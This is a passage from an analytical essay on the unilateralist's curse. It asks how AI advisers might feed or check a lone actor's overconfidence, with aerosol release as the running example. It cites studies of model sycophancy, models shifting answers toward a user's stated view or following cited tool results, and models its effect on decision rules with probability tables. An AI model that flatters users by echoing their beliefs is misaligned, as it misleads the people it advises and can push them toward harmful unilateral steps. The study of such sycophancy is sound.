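Rewriting can also discard useful information. Suppose a government says, "We're convinced that aerosols are safe, because rainfall didn't change in our trial." Rewriting this as "Are aerosols safe?" loses the evidence. A better rewrite is "What does unchanged rainfall in one trial imply about the safety of aerosols?", which keeps the evidence but removes the government's conclusion. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what the user meant, and that people who need emotional support may find the results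 cold.

Pretending to a model that the user won't see its answer is less promising. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* told some models that only an independent grader would read their answers, and they followed the user's mistaken belief about as often as before.

### The opposing case and unselected evidence

Another remedy leaves the user's view in place but makes the model test its answer against the opposite view. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what they would have answered if the user had suggested the reverse. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero without making the models less responsive to genuine evidence. Simply instructing the models not to be sycophantic had a moderate effect and sometimes backfired. Considering the opposite view seems to avoid the main drawback of training, but the study did not test how the models' answers affected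 people's decisions.

Users can do something similar themselves. Suppose an actor says it rates a step at +0.5, and the adviser answers −0.25. In a fresh conversation, the actor claims to rate the same step at −0.5, and the adviser answers −0.75. The answer moved half as much as the stated view, so s is 0.5, and the adviser's own estimate must be −1. Real advice rarely comes as a number, but a large difference between the two answers would still be a warning that the adviser is shifting its answers toward the user's view.

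Another part of the problem is that the optimist has too few reasons for doubt. Asking the adviser for the strongest case against a plan before discussing its merits addresses this. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* proposes prompts that encourage users to reconsider before the adviser endorses anything, with further interventions if a user keeps seeking validation. There are no results showing whether these proposals work. An adviser that always argues the other side would also give doubters reasons to act, which could persuade a reluctant actor to take a harmful step.

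An adviser would avoid feeding an optimist's confidence if it chose evidence without regard to the user's view. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, random examples helped people more than deliberately contradictory ones. For aerosols, the adviser might summarize every trial that met a standard fixed in advance. This would take more time and give the user less relevant evidence, since a fair sample of research may contain little about the decision at hand.

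However, the user must not choose the evidence. The models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* usually followed an apparently reliable source over the user when the two backed different wrong answers. That could help a neutral database outweigh an optimist's opinion. But most models responded almost as strongly when the user merely reported a lookup tool's result, so an optimist could get much the same effect by citing a favourable report.

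### The principle of conformity

All these remedies try to improve each actor's judgment, while the principle of conformity changes how actors use it. The principle applies to anyone who is acting for the common good and could take or block a step alone. Bostrom and colleagues ask such actors to become less likely to do either alone, by an amount expected in advance to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

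One way to comply is to share data and reasoning, but real actors may still disagree because they have different starting assumptions. Sharing could be enough for ideal reasoners with the same starting assumptions, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that they can't knowingly disagree.

Actors can also correct for the curse without communicating, by assuming that everyone else has declined to act and applying the optimal margin of caution. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people couldn't calculate this margin, partly because values are seldom easy to express as numbers. An AI adviser could help with the calculation, but it would still need a rough estimate of how many other actors there were.

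The remaining approach is to think independently but defer to the group when acting, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor might follow existing laws and customs, press for a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. National laws help less with global risks, because the most permissive nation can then decide for everyone.

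The table compares some of these rules for five actors whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The harmful step has a value of −1 and the good step +1.

| Rule | Harmful step taken | Good step missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor follows its own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Each actor keeps a margin of 1 | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| One actor, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
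| The actors average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A majority vote also protects the group from bad advice, because one very confident optimist has only one vote. If the adviser pushes everybody beyond their own view, the chance of a harmful step rises to 76.7% when anyone can act alone, but is only 10.6% with a majority vote. This suggests that the choice of decision rule could matter more than making the adviser franker.

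But a vote works only if everyone abides by it. If one randomly chosen actor goes ahead regardless of the result, the chance of the harmful step rises from 3.1% to about 17%. If that actor is always the optimist, it returns to 57.8%.

An imagined vote needs no agreement with others, but it works only if the actor knows what they think. People tend to assume that others share their leaning, and Conlon and Schwardmann's more supportive chatbot didn't correct this. An optimist could therefore imagine a vote and wrongly conclude that most others would support acting.

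### Telling the optimist about the others

Suppose five governments can each release aerosols, and four have decided against it. The fifth estimates the value of a release at +1 and asks its AI adviser to help with the launch. An agreeable adviser would draft the plan, but a better one might point out that the other four declined and ask what they might have known.

That reply should change the decision if the refusals were independent. As in the calculation of the optimal margin, assume that step values and errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Before considering the others, the fifth government should discount its estimate to a best guess of +0.5 and put the chance that the step is beneficial at 76%. It then weights each possible value V by the probability that all four others would decline a step with that value:

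p(V | own estimate and four refusals) ∝ p(V | own estimate) × F(−V)^4

A refusal is much more likely if the step is harmful, so the best guess falls to −0.54 and the chance that the step is beneficial falls to 14%.

If the other four governments all relied on the same estimate, perhaps from the same AI adviser, their refusals count as only one. The fifth government's best guess is then +0.06, just enough for it to go ahead. Refusals are also weaker evidence against acting if the other governments were cautious. If each would act only on an estimate above 1.13, the best margin for a group of five, the fifth government's best guess is just below zero. A government that applies this margin itself has already allowed for the others' refusals and shouldn't lower its estimate for them again.

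Asking what the others may have known is therefore more useful than just counting them. The fifth government might discover that the others had seen a worrying rainfall study, or that they had simply run out of money.

A neutral adviser may not be able to give this advice, because governments seldom announce what they have decided not to do. The company running the adviser might have records of all five conversations, but revealing them would breach confidentiality. The adviser could still ask the government to imagine that everyone else had declined. An adviser that shares the optimist's mistake about aerosols is a harder problem, since it might describe the refusals as timid. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such advice restrains people.

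### The case for acting alone

A critic might reply that optimists need less restraint. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, since they copy those around them, stay loyal to their group and risk punishment for dissent. A general principle of conformity would add to that pressure and slow progress, when finding better ways of doing things is already hard. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the post claims that the dangers are well understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. It concludes that people who oppose a step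 should point to its specific harms.

The claim about weapons is doubtful. In the late 1970s, when perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at *The Progressive* magazine figured out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was harmful. Joseph Rotblat also had good intentions when he decided to tell colleagues about fission.

In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues call it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. The 2016 version drops Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so an imagined vote among them would have stopped him.

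They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. They add that the vote could include people affected by the step as well as those able to take it, and that many members of the public might have supported Ellsberg. Widening the vote seems reasonable, but it weakens the principle as a restraint because an optimist could choose whichever group agreed.

Another reply is that the curse may have been useful because it offset an opposite bias. If scholars once deferred too much to authority, the tendency of the boldest to act alone could have brought them closer to the right balance. Removing the curse but not the deference would then make matters worse. The working paper also considers that people who defied the majority may just have been lucky, having in effect made a single bet on science that was unwise but turned out well. Such luck would be no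 reason to keep betting, but a continuing bias towards conformity would be a reason to leave the curse alone.

A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that the curse applies only when everyone is trying to serve the common good. Schindler's and Tubman's opponents were not, so those two cases provide little evidence about whether well-meaning people should defer to one another. The distinction matters but is easy to abuse, because an optimist can always decide that the others are cowardly or corrupt, and an agreeable adviser may endorse that judgment.

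The working paper also raises the political worry that a norm of conformity could help powerful groups, including criminal ones, hold together. If an AI adviser reminded every potential whistleblower that their colleagues had stayed silent, it could protect the people those whistleblowers might have exposed.

### When encouragement helps

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but says that society often manages the problem already. Countries negotiate over pollution until the powerful ones at least grudgingly agree. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such dangers. Entrepreneurs should know they will probably fail, but society benefits when they try.

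He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing: rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. His examples include experiments that alter flu viruses and the introduction of leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments were badly equipped to control pollution. He expects future AI to combine all three conditions.

In the model, the existing level of caution matters a lot. The confirming adviser in this table makes every estimate 50% stronger. One group of five keeps a margin of 1, while a more cautious group won't act on an estimate below 2.

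| Margin | Adviser | Harmful step taken | Good step missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| 1 | Confirming | 21.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | None | 0.7% | 42.2% |
| 2 | Confirming | 4.8% | 10.0% |

If good and harmful opportunities are equally common, encouragement adds far more harmful steps than good ones in the group with a margin of 1. In the timid group, it adds about 32 good steps in every hundred and only four harmful ones. Encouragement could therefore do a lot of good among people who are much too afraid to act. But if the harm were ten times larger than anyone estimated, as it might be with an engineered virus, the four harmful steps would outweigh the 32 good ones.

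Before encouraging someone to act alone, an adviser should find out why the others held back. Silence from colleagues who fear losing their jobs is weak evidence against a step, while refusals from people who had studied the step and were free to take it are strong evidence. The adviser should also ask whether anyone could stop or reverse the step if it went wrong.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a way to keep some of the benefits of dissent: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." An AI adviser could help a scientist develop an unpopular theory about aerosols and argue for it in public, but refuse to help with a release that other governments had rejected. This approach fails when speaking is the dangerous step, as it may have been for Rotblat.
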